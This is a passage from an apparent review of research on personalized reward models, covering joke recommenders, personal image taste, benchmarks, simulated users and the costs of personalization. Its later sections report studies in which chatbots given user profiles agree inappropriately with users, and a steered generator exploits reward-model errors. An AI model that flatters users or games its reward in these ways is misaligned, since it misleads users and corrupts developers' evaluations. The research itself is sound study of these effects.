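The retest correlation of 0.49 mentioned earlier is for the 1-to-7 ratings. It comes from 407 people in the second study who judged the same jokes again, most of them after four to seven days. Rosenbusch and Visser treat people's consistency with their own earlier judgments as the highest accuracy a model could reach. They conclude that their predictions nearly reached that level for the good-or-bad verdicts and exceeded it for the ratings.

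The real ceiling is higher, because a person's second rating also contains error. With a correlation of 0.49, the second rating explains only 0.49², or 24%, of the variance in the first. A model with perfect knowledge of everyone's lasting reactions would explain 49%. The best model in the second study explained 33.8%, more than the same person's repeat rating would, but it left almost a third of the variance that is predictable in principle unexplained. The true shortfall may be larger, because answers given in the same sitting can also reflect passing moods.

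### Jester and its ten test jokes

Jester, a joke-recommending website that opened in 1998, worked only from ratings. Its first version looked for the one earlier user whose ratings were most like the visitor's. This took longer as the number of users grew, and the site crashed when news coverage brought in a crowd. Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues (2001), in *Eigentaste*, describe the algorithm that replaced it:

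1. Every new user rates the same ten jokes by clicking on a bar that runs from −10 to +10.
2. Principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, finds the two directions in which people's ten ratings differ most. Each person becomes a point on a plane.
3. The algorithm divides the plane into rectangles, with smaller ones near the crowded center, and treats the people in each rectangle as a group.
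4. It averages each group's ratings of the other 90 jokes and recommends the highest-rated ones to new members of the group.

The two directions accounted for nearly half of the variance in the ten ratings, but the researchers could not find an intuitive meaning for either. The learned functions described earlier have the same problem.

To measure accuracy, Goldberg and colleagues compared predicted ratings with real ones from users whose data they had kept out of training.

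| Prediction | Average error, as a share of the scale | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| The joke's average rating | 0.203 | 4.1 |
| The rating of the most similar user | 0.237 | 4.7 |
| The average of the 80 most similar users | 0.187 | 3.7 |
| Eigentaste | 0.187 | 3.7 |

Predicting a user's ratings from those of the most similar user was less accurate than using the overall average, because one person's ratings are too noisy. Averaging the ratings of a larger group of similar users reduced the error, up to about 80 users. Beyond that, the group became less like the user, and the error rose back toward that of the overall average.

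Eigentaste's error was about 8% lower than the error from predicting each joke's average rating. This small gain may not all come from taste. The researchers adjusted the ratings for each joke's average but not for each person's, so the groups may partly separate generous raters from harsh ones. Raters differed a lot in generosity. *When are recommender systems useful?* (2007) reports that a user's own average predicted Jester ratings much better than the joke's average did, whereas the movie's average was a good predictor of movie ratings. A fairer baseline would have combined the joke's average with the user's.

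Later work suggests that predictions based on ratings alone can't get much more accurate. *Statistical Inferences of Linear Forms for Noisy Matrix Completion* (2019) looked for shared patterns in three sets of Jester ratings and estimated that the variation those patterns didn't explain had a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5.1 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.5 produces an average error of about 3.6 points, close to Eigentaste's 3.7. The method in *Radial Neighborhood Smoothing Recommender System* (2025) predicted ratings of movies and video games more accurately than the methods it was compared with, but on Jester it did slightly worse than a standard method that relies on similar users.

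The remainder includes lasting reactions to particular jokes as well as error. Jester's algorithms could not search for the causes of those reactions because they represented each joke only by a number, whereas a reward model built on a language model processes the joke's text.

### Personal taste in generated images

Images allow a more modern test because developers already have strong shared reward models for them. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent image generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. The images included paintings, fashion, food and architecture. About 200 people each rated 365 images on average, and each image had 15 raters. Raters used a slider from "bad" to "excellent" to judge how beautiful each image was and how much they liked it.

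The researchers used these data, along with earlier ratings of artworks and photographs, to train a personal reward model called PAMELA. Its inputs are the image, the text prompt, a description of the image's content and style, and facts about the rater such as age and gender. It also learns a code for each person in the training data, which can capture tastes that those facts don't explain.

A new user has no code, so the system builds one from 15 images the person has rated. It represents each image as a list of numbers and averages the lists, giving more weight to images with higher ratings, to get a rough profile of what the person likes. It then blends the codes of the five people in the training data with the most similar profiles.

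Maerten and colleagues tested this on 27 new people and compared it with existing shared reward models. The best of these was HPSv3, which learned from pooled human preferences. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that the model picked the preferred image 72.8% to 85.4% of the time on three test sets of pooled choices. The table shows how often each model put two of the new images in the right order.

| Test | HPSv3 | PAMELA |
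|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Average ratings | 67.7% | 68.0% |

For the second row, the researchers removed the information about individuals from PAMELA, which made it a shared reward model.

### How much of the lead is personal?

PAMELA's two-point lead is small, and some of it could come from training data that more closely matched the test data. PAMELA had trained on images from the same two generators and on ratings from the same study, while the researchers used HPSv3 as it was. The most direct check would be to have the version of PAMELA without personal information predict the 27 people's individual ratings, but the comparison with HPSv3 uses that version only for average ratings.

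The closest substitute is an experiment in which Maerten and colleagues retrained PAMELA without some of its inputs. The results are higher than the figures above because they are averages over the generated images, the artworks and the photographs.

| Version | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without personal codes | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Without facts such as age and gender | 73.8% | 70.3% |

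The personal code improved predictions by about two points for people whose ratings had trained the model, but it made predictions worse for new people. So personal codes probably don't explain PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 among new people, unless the codes work differently on the generated images than on the other two sets. Training on similar images and ratings is the more likely explanation. Age, gender and similar facts could also have contributed, but removing them made predictions for new people only 0.3 points worse.

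PAMELA's accuracy also changed little with the number of images each new person rated. With five images, it was about 64% accurate, no better than HPSv3. It reached 66.3% with 15 images but fell back to about 65% with 20 or 25. More information about someone shouldn't make predictions worse, so either the blending method is crude or differences of a point or so are due to chance. The 66.3% is also the best result from all the settings the researchers tried, so it slightly overstates PAMELA's accuracy.

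A better way to isolate individual taste is to look only at pairs of images that people ranked in opposite orders. A shared reward model gives everyone the same order, so it is right about half the time on these pairs. PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data, who had supplied hundreds of ratings, and 55.2% of the time for new people, who had supplied 15. It had therefore learned something about individual taste in both groups.

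Many of the remaining mistakes involved near-ties. People using a slider almost never give two images exactly the same score, so even a tiny difference counts as a preference. Leaving out pairs with similar ratings raised PAMELA's accuracy to nearly 80%. HPSv3 improved almost as much, so the gain shows that clear preferences are easier to predict, not that they are more personal.

### Images made for one person

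Maerten and colleagues also used the reward models to steer an image generator. A language model wrote 20 variations of a request, the generator turned each into an image, and a reward model picked the best one. This process repeated up to five times. Each of six people from the training data then compared images optimized for that person, images optimized for one of the others, images optimized with a shared reward model, and the original image.

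A Bradley-Terry model turned 7,650 comparisons into scores on the Elo scale used in chess. The last column converts each score into the chance of beating the original image.

| Image | Score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimized for another person | 1038 | 53% |
| Original | 1016 | – |
| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimized with Q-Align, another shared model | 922 | 37% |

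People preferred images made for them to images made for somebody else, but only about 54% of the time. PAMELA's advantage over HPSv3 was much larger, and about three-quarters of it remained when the images were made for somebody else. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better reward model rather than from personalization.

The two shared models made the images worse than the originals. According to the researchers, the images drifted toward an oversaturated "AI look", which happens when a generator exploits errors in a reward model. HPSv3 was only two points less accurate than PAMELA at ranking existing images, so ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave when another model optimizes against it.

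### Preferences written to order

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing reward models on preferences that never waver, which would remove the problem of noise. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person and each with a list of points that the person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

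When Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers with the list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Without the list, it was the most accurate model tested, at 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' inability to work out what a particular person wants.

But in the main test, the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person. A score of 75.9% therefore measures how often an answer that suits one person also looks better in general, not how well a model learns someone's taste. For instance, one question was about a problem at work, and the person wanted advice on talking to a supervisor. Most people would think a good answer should include that.

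The rejected answers were also slightly worse in accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Human judges gave them between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 on these measures, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. After training on similar pairs, a simple program using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds of answer apart 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, though Ma and colleagues take it as evidence that style reveals little about which answer was chosen.

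A separate experiment did supply personal information, namely up to ten of the person's past questions. Adding these directly made ordinary reward models less accurate. Training another model to turn the questions into a list of the person's likely preferences, and giving the reward model that list, usually restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original result. As with the written summaries described earlier, reward models seem to use stated preferences better than the raw history behind them.

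A reward model's rank on the benchmark was only weakly related to its rank at choosing among 16 answers from a small language model. Across six reward models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, which was higher than for two earlier benchmarks. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second at choosing answers, and with only six models, one mismatch like this has a large effect on the correlation.

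No real person chose between these answers. The benchmark can show whether a model recognizes an answer that meets someone's stated wishes, but a sense of humor is hard to state as a list of points to cover.

### Simulated people

Real ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often test personal reward models on simulated users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) built such users from ten existing reward models. Each user has a set of weights, and their score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. The researchers could create thousands of users by drawing weights at random, then have each user pick a favorite from eight good answers to the same request.

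These users disagree a lot. The most popular answer won a majority of their votes for only about half of the requests. When the researchers instead told one reward model to judge as different kinds of people, such as members of a certain profession, it won a majority for close to 90% of them. Disagreement is useful in a test of personalization, but there are several reasons to doubt that success with these users would carry over to people.

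The first limitation is that every simulated taste in PersonalLLM is a mixture of the same ten functions. The method of Bose and colleagues assumes that people's tastes are structured this way too. It consistently did best on PersonalLLM, but it had an advantage because the test shares its assumption, and real tastes may not reduce to ten functions.

Simulated users also have perfect retest reliability, because a formula determines their scores. A system that had the ten functions could calculate all ten of a user's weights from nine well-chosen ratings, because the weights must add up to 1. For a person whose ratings have a retest correlation of 0.49, nine ratings would give only a rough estimate of the weights.

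The disagreement between PersonalLLM's simulated users may have little to do with taste. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found consistent differences in values between those built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. PersonalLLM's ten reward models are also built on different base models, including Llama and Gemma. Two simulated users may therefore disagree because Meta and Google trained on different text, and a system that learns to tell those users apart may have learned nothing about how people differ.

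Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from a large sample of Americans. The simulated users' answers were spread much like the real ones, with a similarity of 0.839 out of 1. This is a weak test, because several ordinary language models came close. Among Black Americans, for example, the similarity was 0.833 for the simulated users and 0.823 for ada, a small early OpenAI model. More importantly, a population can have the right spread of opinions even if none of its members resembles a real person.

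A model can predict a group's preferences accurately but still often miss an individual's favorite. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had about 500 people talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the same conversations, and asked it to rank the chatbots as that person would. Over the whole group, the simulated and human results were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. But GPT-4o identified the person's favorite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

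Zollo and colleagues do not claim that PersonalLLM's users are realistic. They compare it to ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs that drove progress in computer vision even though sorting 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task. The comparison is fair for developing methods, but PersonalLLM doesn't measure how accurately a method would predict a real person's taste.

### Noise, few ratings or weak models

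Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent their participants were. Participants ranked the four chatbots and rated them from 0 to 100 in the same sitting, and the two methods agreed on the favorite only 68.8% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested consistency over a longer period. Ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, then judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones.

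Repeating 68% of choices does not mean that the best possible prediction is 68% accurate. If people choose their usual favorite in each pair 80% of the time, their two answers match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A model that knew every usual favorite would then be right 80% of the time. In the opposite case, people are certain about 36% of the pairs and toss a coin over the rest. They again repeat 68% of their choices, but no model could be more than 68% accurate. In general, if people repeat a share s of their choices, the ceiling lies between s and

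(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

Noise in people's choices also makes a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose people choose their usual favorite 80% of the time and a model matches 66% of their choices. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the people's slips, it identifies the usual favorite about 77% of the time. This second figure matters more to someone who will use the system for months.

Weak reward models also limit accuracy, at least when developers use them without further training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that existing reward models predicted people's strong preferences with an average accuracy of 58.8%, even with personal information about the user in the prompt. A simple model reached 72.8% after learning from other people's choices how to weigh about a dozen features of the answers. By the formula above, the ceiling for strong preferences is between 74% and 85%,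 but this estimate is imprecise because only ten people were retested.

Training doesn't always help much. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of personalized answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings, roughly the same as much larger AI judges such as GPT-5.4. The trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so the low correlation may be due to the ratings as much as the models. The paper argues that, ideally, the person the answer is for should judge it.

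Bose and colleagues found that predictions for new users kept improving as those users supplied more choices. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one person's past judgments and asked them to predict that person's next ones. For most people, this worked better than using somebody else's examples, and the advantage was largest with four to eight examples. A few choices can therefore help predict a person's taste, though they may help very little when people disagree, as the 55.2% for PAMELA's new users shows.

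For a new user, the main limit on prediction is probably the shortage of ratings. This matters less as ratings accumulate, because errors average out. But PAMELA was right about only 61.4% of contested pairs even for people who had rated hundreds of images, where a lack of data is a less convincing explanation. Either their opinions of those images waver or the model is missing something lasting about their taste. Having the same people rate the same images again would show which.

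## Whether personal reward models give people output they prefer, and at what cost

A reward model that predicts well which of two jokes a person will prefer can still lead a language model to write jokes that disappoint them. Predicting the choice only requires ranking existing text. When the reward model steers a language model, the result also depends on what the language model can write and how much the reward model's errors distort the writing.

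Few studies have asked people to judge output made for them. The image study by Maerten and colleagues did, and participants only slightly preferred images made for them to images made for somebody else. A reward model, rather than people, evaluated the answers written from PLUS summaries.

### Steering a language model word by word

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested how well personal reward models guide a language model. They argue that retraining a language model for each user would cost too much and that best-of-N sampling is too slow. They used reward-guided decoding instead, which brings in the reward model while the language model is still writing. Language models write in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The method gives every likely next token a score,

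token's score = log-probability from the language model + w × reward for the text so far plus that token

and adds the token with the highest score. The weight w controls how much the reward model influences the text. Reward models usually learn from complete answers, but here they have to judge fragments, such as a joke that has no punch line yet.

Rezk and colleagues first checked how often this combined score ranked the answer a person preferred above the one they rejected. On summaries of Reddit posts, the shared functions of Bose and colleagues were 82.6% accurate alone and about 81% accurate when combined with a language model. A simpler method, with a small network for each person, was 76.8% accurate alone but only 50% to 55% accurate when combined, which is close to guessing.

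On PRISM, a shared reward model predicted choices with 77.9% accuracy, better than every personal one. The best personal method reached 74.3%, and the method of Bose and colleagues reached 66.0%. Bose and colleagues had reported a ten-point advantage over a shared reward model on the same dataset, but according to Rezk and colleagues, the published code does not reproduce it. This weakens the evidence that a handful of comparisons is enough to learn someone's taste.

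### People's own titles as the standard

To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from research papers. The language model writes a title from a paper's abstract, and the benchmark compares it with the author's own title without using an AI judge. In a ranking test, the reward models also choose between the author's title and the title of a similar paper by someone else.

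The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters. Word overlap runs from 0 to 100.

| Method | Accuracy at choosing the author's title | Word overlap with the author's title |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Shared functions with personal weights | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Small network for each person | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| Random example titles in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
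| Example titles from similar papers in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Accuracy at ranking did not predict the quality of the output. The shared reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than the one with personal weights, but the titles they produced were equally close to the authors' own. Another shared reward model was 84.7% accurate but led to an overlap of only 38.9, well below the language model's score alone.

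A better reward model might still lead to better writing. With a smaller language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the three reward models in the table all produced the same overlap, 45.47, compared with 43.83 for the language model alone. The three results would be unlikely to match if the reward models' scores had much influence on the words. The improvement probably came from something the three had in common, such as always taking the highest-scoring token. Giving the reward more weight, or using it in another way, might have revealed a difference between good and bad reward models.

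Putting examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model once the language model was large enough. At 0.5 billion parameters, the examples made the titles slightly worse than using neither method. At 3 billion, examples from similar papers beat the best reward model by 1.7 points, and at 7 billion by 2.9. If the trend holds, examples would also work better for current chatbots, which are far larger. But some of the gain may not come from personalization, because examples also show a model what titles in a field usually look like.

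Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to compare the output it had helped produce with that of the unaided language model. One reward model rated the titles it had helped produce higher 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly further from the authors' titles than the unaided model's were. A developer who relied on those ratings would have concluded that the reward model improved almost every title.

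### Does word overlap measure taste?

A common formula for word overlap is

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the first text + words in the second text)

Suppose a researcher who enjoys playful titles called a paper "Why cats ignore us". The title "Why cats ignore their owners" shares three words with it, so the overlap is 6/9, or 67 on the benchmark's scale. "The cold shoulder has whiskers" scores 0, although the researcher might like it more than their own title. A measure of similar meaning, which Rezk and colleagues also used, would give this title a fairer score but would still compare it with only one of the many titles the researcher might enjoy.

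Word overlap is even less suitable for judging jokes. In the joke about Descartes and the bartender, changing one word, from "I don't think" to "I don't know", ruins the punch line. People's own writing may also differ from what they like to read. Someone may write plain emails but love absurd comedy, or write bad puns because good ones are hard to think of.

Another weakness of the ranking test is that the rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. The shared reward model reached 85% without knowing who the author was, which suggests that the choice depended more on subject than on taste. Still, the benchmark is a useful check on circular results because its evidence is the author's real title, not a reward model's output. Rezk and colleagues list humor among the areas that still need testing.

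### Judging an answer for a stranger

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested personalization with human judges. A language model first listed facts about each user from real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Three annotators and five language models then labeled which facts were relevant to a new request. Finally, the language models wrote one generic answer and one that used the relevant facts, and the annotators rated which they preferred on a scale from 1 to 5.

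Errors appeared at every step. The language model often inferred a lasting trait from a single event. After one translation request, for example, it concluded that the user was learning French. It also treated a fictional cover letter as evidence of the user's own career. The annotators judged only about 20% of the facts relevant to a request, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem irrelevant personalization.

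At the last step, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, where 3 means no preference. These answers used only facts that most of the annotators had already judged relevant, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse. All five language models rated the personalized answers higher than people did. Some of them gave higher ratings for phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which made no difference to the annotators.

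Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. Part of the problem is disagreement between the annotators, whose ratings correlated with one another at 0.325. But averaging three annotators' ratings reduces the effect of that disagreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average has a reliability of about 0.59, so a perfect prediction of general opinion would correlate with it at about 0.77, the square root of the reliability. Disagreement alone therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.3. A shortage of data may explain much of the rest, because the annotators rated only 367 answer-fact pairs.

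None of this shows whether the WildChat users would have liked their answers, because the annotators were strangers who saw a list of facts about each user. A stranger can judge whether a Java programmer would want an example in Java, but has little chance of knowing which of two absurd jokes that programmer would laugh at. Leder and colleagues found that people are only moderately good at rating art on behalf of others. The reward models were also shared and predicted the annotators' average opinion, so the 0.3 doesn't measure how well a personal reward model can learn one person's taste.

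### Losses on safety and reasoning

Personalization can also damage abilities unrelated to taste. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of raters opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented users | 100% | 98% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 5 people | 49% | 27% |
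| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% |

The most accurate method learned a code for each rater and trained on everyone's choices together. It did up to 6% better than a separate reward model for each rater. The gains over a shared reward model were largest for the invented users of P-SOUPS, whose preferences the designers had deliberately made opposite. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset of real people's choices, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. The majority's choice already matched each of the five people 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalize.

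The method that performed best on average was not the best for every user. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model learned this user's preferences well, while the method that pooled data learned them only partly. If personalization is meant to help people with unusual tastes, an average over all users can hide its failure to help them.

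Dong and colleagues then took a reward model that was already good at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one user's choices. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests these abilities, fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the "personalization tax". The loss appeared with both sets of simulated users but hardly at all with the Reddit summaries.

This probably happens because further training changes the parameters that the reward model uses to judge safety and reasoning. Someone's choices between brief and detailed answers contain few examples of a correct answer beating a wrong one, so training on them does little to preserve the model's ability to tell the two apart. A reward model may even learn that short answers are always better, and then give a careful solution to a math problem a lower score. With PersonalLLM, the model also learns to imitate another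 reward model, including its mistakes.

Dong and colleagues compared each personal reward model with the original, so some of the loss may come from further training on narrow data, regardless of who supplied it. Training the original for just as long on pooled choices would show how much of the loss is due to personalization.

### Keeping other standards fixed

A developer can achieve Gârbacea's "bounded personalization" by leaving the shared reward model for accuracy and safety unchanged and training a separate personal one for style. Training the personal model then can't erase anything the shared model learned, but the result still depends on how the developer combines the two scores.

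Suppose an accurate but dull answer gets 5 for quality and 2 for style, and a lively but wrong one gets 3 for quality and 5 for style. If the developer adds the scores, the wrong answer wins by 8 to 7. If the developer first rejects any answer that scores below 4 for quality, the wrong one is excluded, and the developer uses style only to choose between acceptable answers. TIGER, the system for research ideas, used a shared judge that subtracted points, which is closer to adding the scores than to setting a minimum.

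A minimum standard is only as good as the model that checks it, and changes in style can affect accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training language models to be warm could make them less accurate and more likely to agree with users. A system that optimizes for a preference for a warm tone may therefore stop correcting people.

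### Flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for a correction or qualification. By this standard, a chatbot can give puns to someone who likes them without being sycophantic, but it is being sycophantic if it praises a weak pun because the pun's author is proud of it.

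A test of 14 language models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra length was not the cause. The rate rose for every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

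That study used artificial profiles, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked five models for personal advice. Adding a summary of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The effect therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model.

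*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that extract memories from past chats were more sycophantic than models that read the chats themselves, and that the extraction step caused much of the increase. Summaries may therefore be riskier than the conversations they are drawn from, which is a drawback for methods like PLUS, in which summaries otherwise worked better than raw choices.

All three studies put personal information in the prompt instead of training a personal reward model. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized chatbots affect people over time, notes that personal reward models could produce different behavior. These models could well be worse, because a reward model that learns from someone who always picks the more flattering answer will reward flattery directly.

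It is not clear how many people would teach a reward model to flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. But these are averages over many raters. If some people like flattery and others dislike it, their choices nearly cancel out in a shared reward model, while personal reward models would learn each person's preference and flatter the people who like it.

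### Less exposure to unfamiliar work

A shared score tends to give everybody the same output. Personal scores let the output vary from person to person, but each person may see a narrower range. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this trade-off in *The Basic B**** Effect*.

Researchers asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two AI agents then picked the same number of items for each person, one with no information about the person and the other with a summary of their ChatGPT history. The table compares the agents' choices with people's own, in standard deviations.

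| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread over genres | +0.29 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Average difference between items | +0.29 | −0.18 |

For the last row, the researchers represented each item as a list of numbers and measured the distances between the items chosen for each person. The generic agent picked items that were far more popular than the ones people picked. The personalized agent picked less popular items, but its choices for each person were slightly narrower on one of the two measures. The narrowing was greater when agents chose one item at a time and when they had access to the person's past choices of the same kind of item. A joke app with a personal reward model would probably choose jokes one at a time and have access to the person's past choices of jokes.

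These agents chose from a fixed list once, and nobody measured how much people enjoyed the results. The effect could grow over time, because an app that shows someone only puns gets no evidence that they would also like nonsense. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes personalization as replacing one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Reinforcement learning would make this worse because it turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often each kind of output appears. Suppose a personal reward model gives puns 7 points and nonsense 6.8 for a user who enjoys both. With equal starting probabilities and a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05, the odds in favor of puns are exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55 to 1. The user would get nonsense less than 2% of the time, even though the reward model scored their taste correctly.

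The simplest remedy is to include some items that the personal score didn't choose, as *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) suggests. How much this lowers a person's average rating depends on how strong their dislikes are. If a pun fan from the three-joke example got a nonsense joke one time in ten, their average rating would fall from 9 to 8.3. For the user who enjoys both kinds, the average would barely change, and the extra jokes would show whether their taste had changed. Matz and colleagues suggest letting people choose the amount of exploration.

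### What taste reveals

A record of what people like can reveal things they never chose to share. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) studied the public music playlists of 739 people. Its models predicted traits such as age, gender, smoking and personality with modest accuracy, though better than random guessing.

Ratings can reveal private traits too. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) describes earlier work that inferred people's gender from their ratings with 80% accuracy. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports accuracies on movie data of 76% for gender, 47% for age (seven groups) and 21% for occupation (21 groups). These results may be less alarming than they sound, because when groups differ in size, always guessing the largest one can be right much more often than picking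 a group at random.

None of these studies used jokes, but joke ratings could reveal similar information, since taste in jokes is weakly linked to politics and gender. A few ratings would reveal little about one person, but hundreds, combined with other data, might reveal more.

*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that inferring something about a user is not in itself a privacy violation, since personalization depends on it. It also points out that a system's output can reveal private information even if the stored profile is secure. If a joke app on a shared screen keeps offering jokes about divorce, anyone who sees them may draw conclusions about the user's marriage.

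### Profiles that people can edit

Many of these problems begin with a wrong or unwanted conclusion about someone. One response, proposed by Gârbacea, is to let people correct a written profile of themselves. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes such profiles for recommender systems, where a person can delete a dislike the system inferred by mistake.

Checking user profiles helps. In a small test in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a model flagged doubtful facts about users and the system revised them. The share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. Users could presumably do even better, since they know which facts about them are true.

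Editing a profile does less to fix the other problems. Someone who enjoys praise has no reason to delete that preference, and an accurate profile can still narrow what a person sees. A readable profile is also easier for an intruder to understand than a list of weights. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the profiles that increased inappropriate agreement were short and readable, and they matched the user. The researchers suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correction. A joke app, for example, could use the profile to write jokes but not to comment on the user's own jokes.

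### Asking for a style

People can also say what they want. A request for "a dry joke about cats, with no puns" needs no stored profile, and the person can ask for something else the next day. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) explores a similar idea with a slider that adjusts a chatbot's style during a conversation. Both approaches avoid inferring hidden preferences, though the company may still record the requests.

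Some evidence suggests that simpler ways of capturing a person's taste can work as well as learned ones. Nam and colleagues found that survey answers predicted people's choices about as well as learned summaries did. In tests by Rezk and colleagues, putting examples in the prompt worked better than using personal reward models. A user could, for instance, paste in three favorite jokes and ask for more like them.

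But in the caption contest study, describing a typical reader to a model helped far less than training it on readers' choices. People may find it hard to put their own taste in humor into words, and they can't ask for a kind of joke they have never come across. Asking every time also takes effort that personalization is supposed to save.
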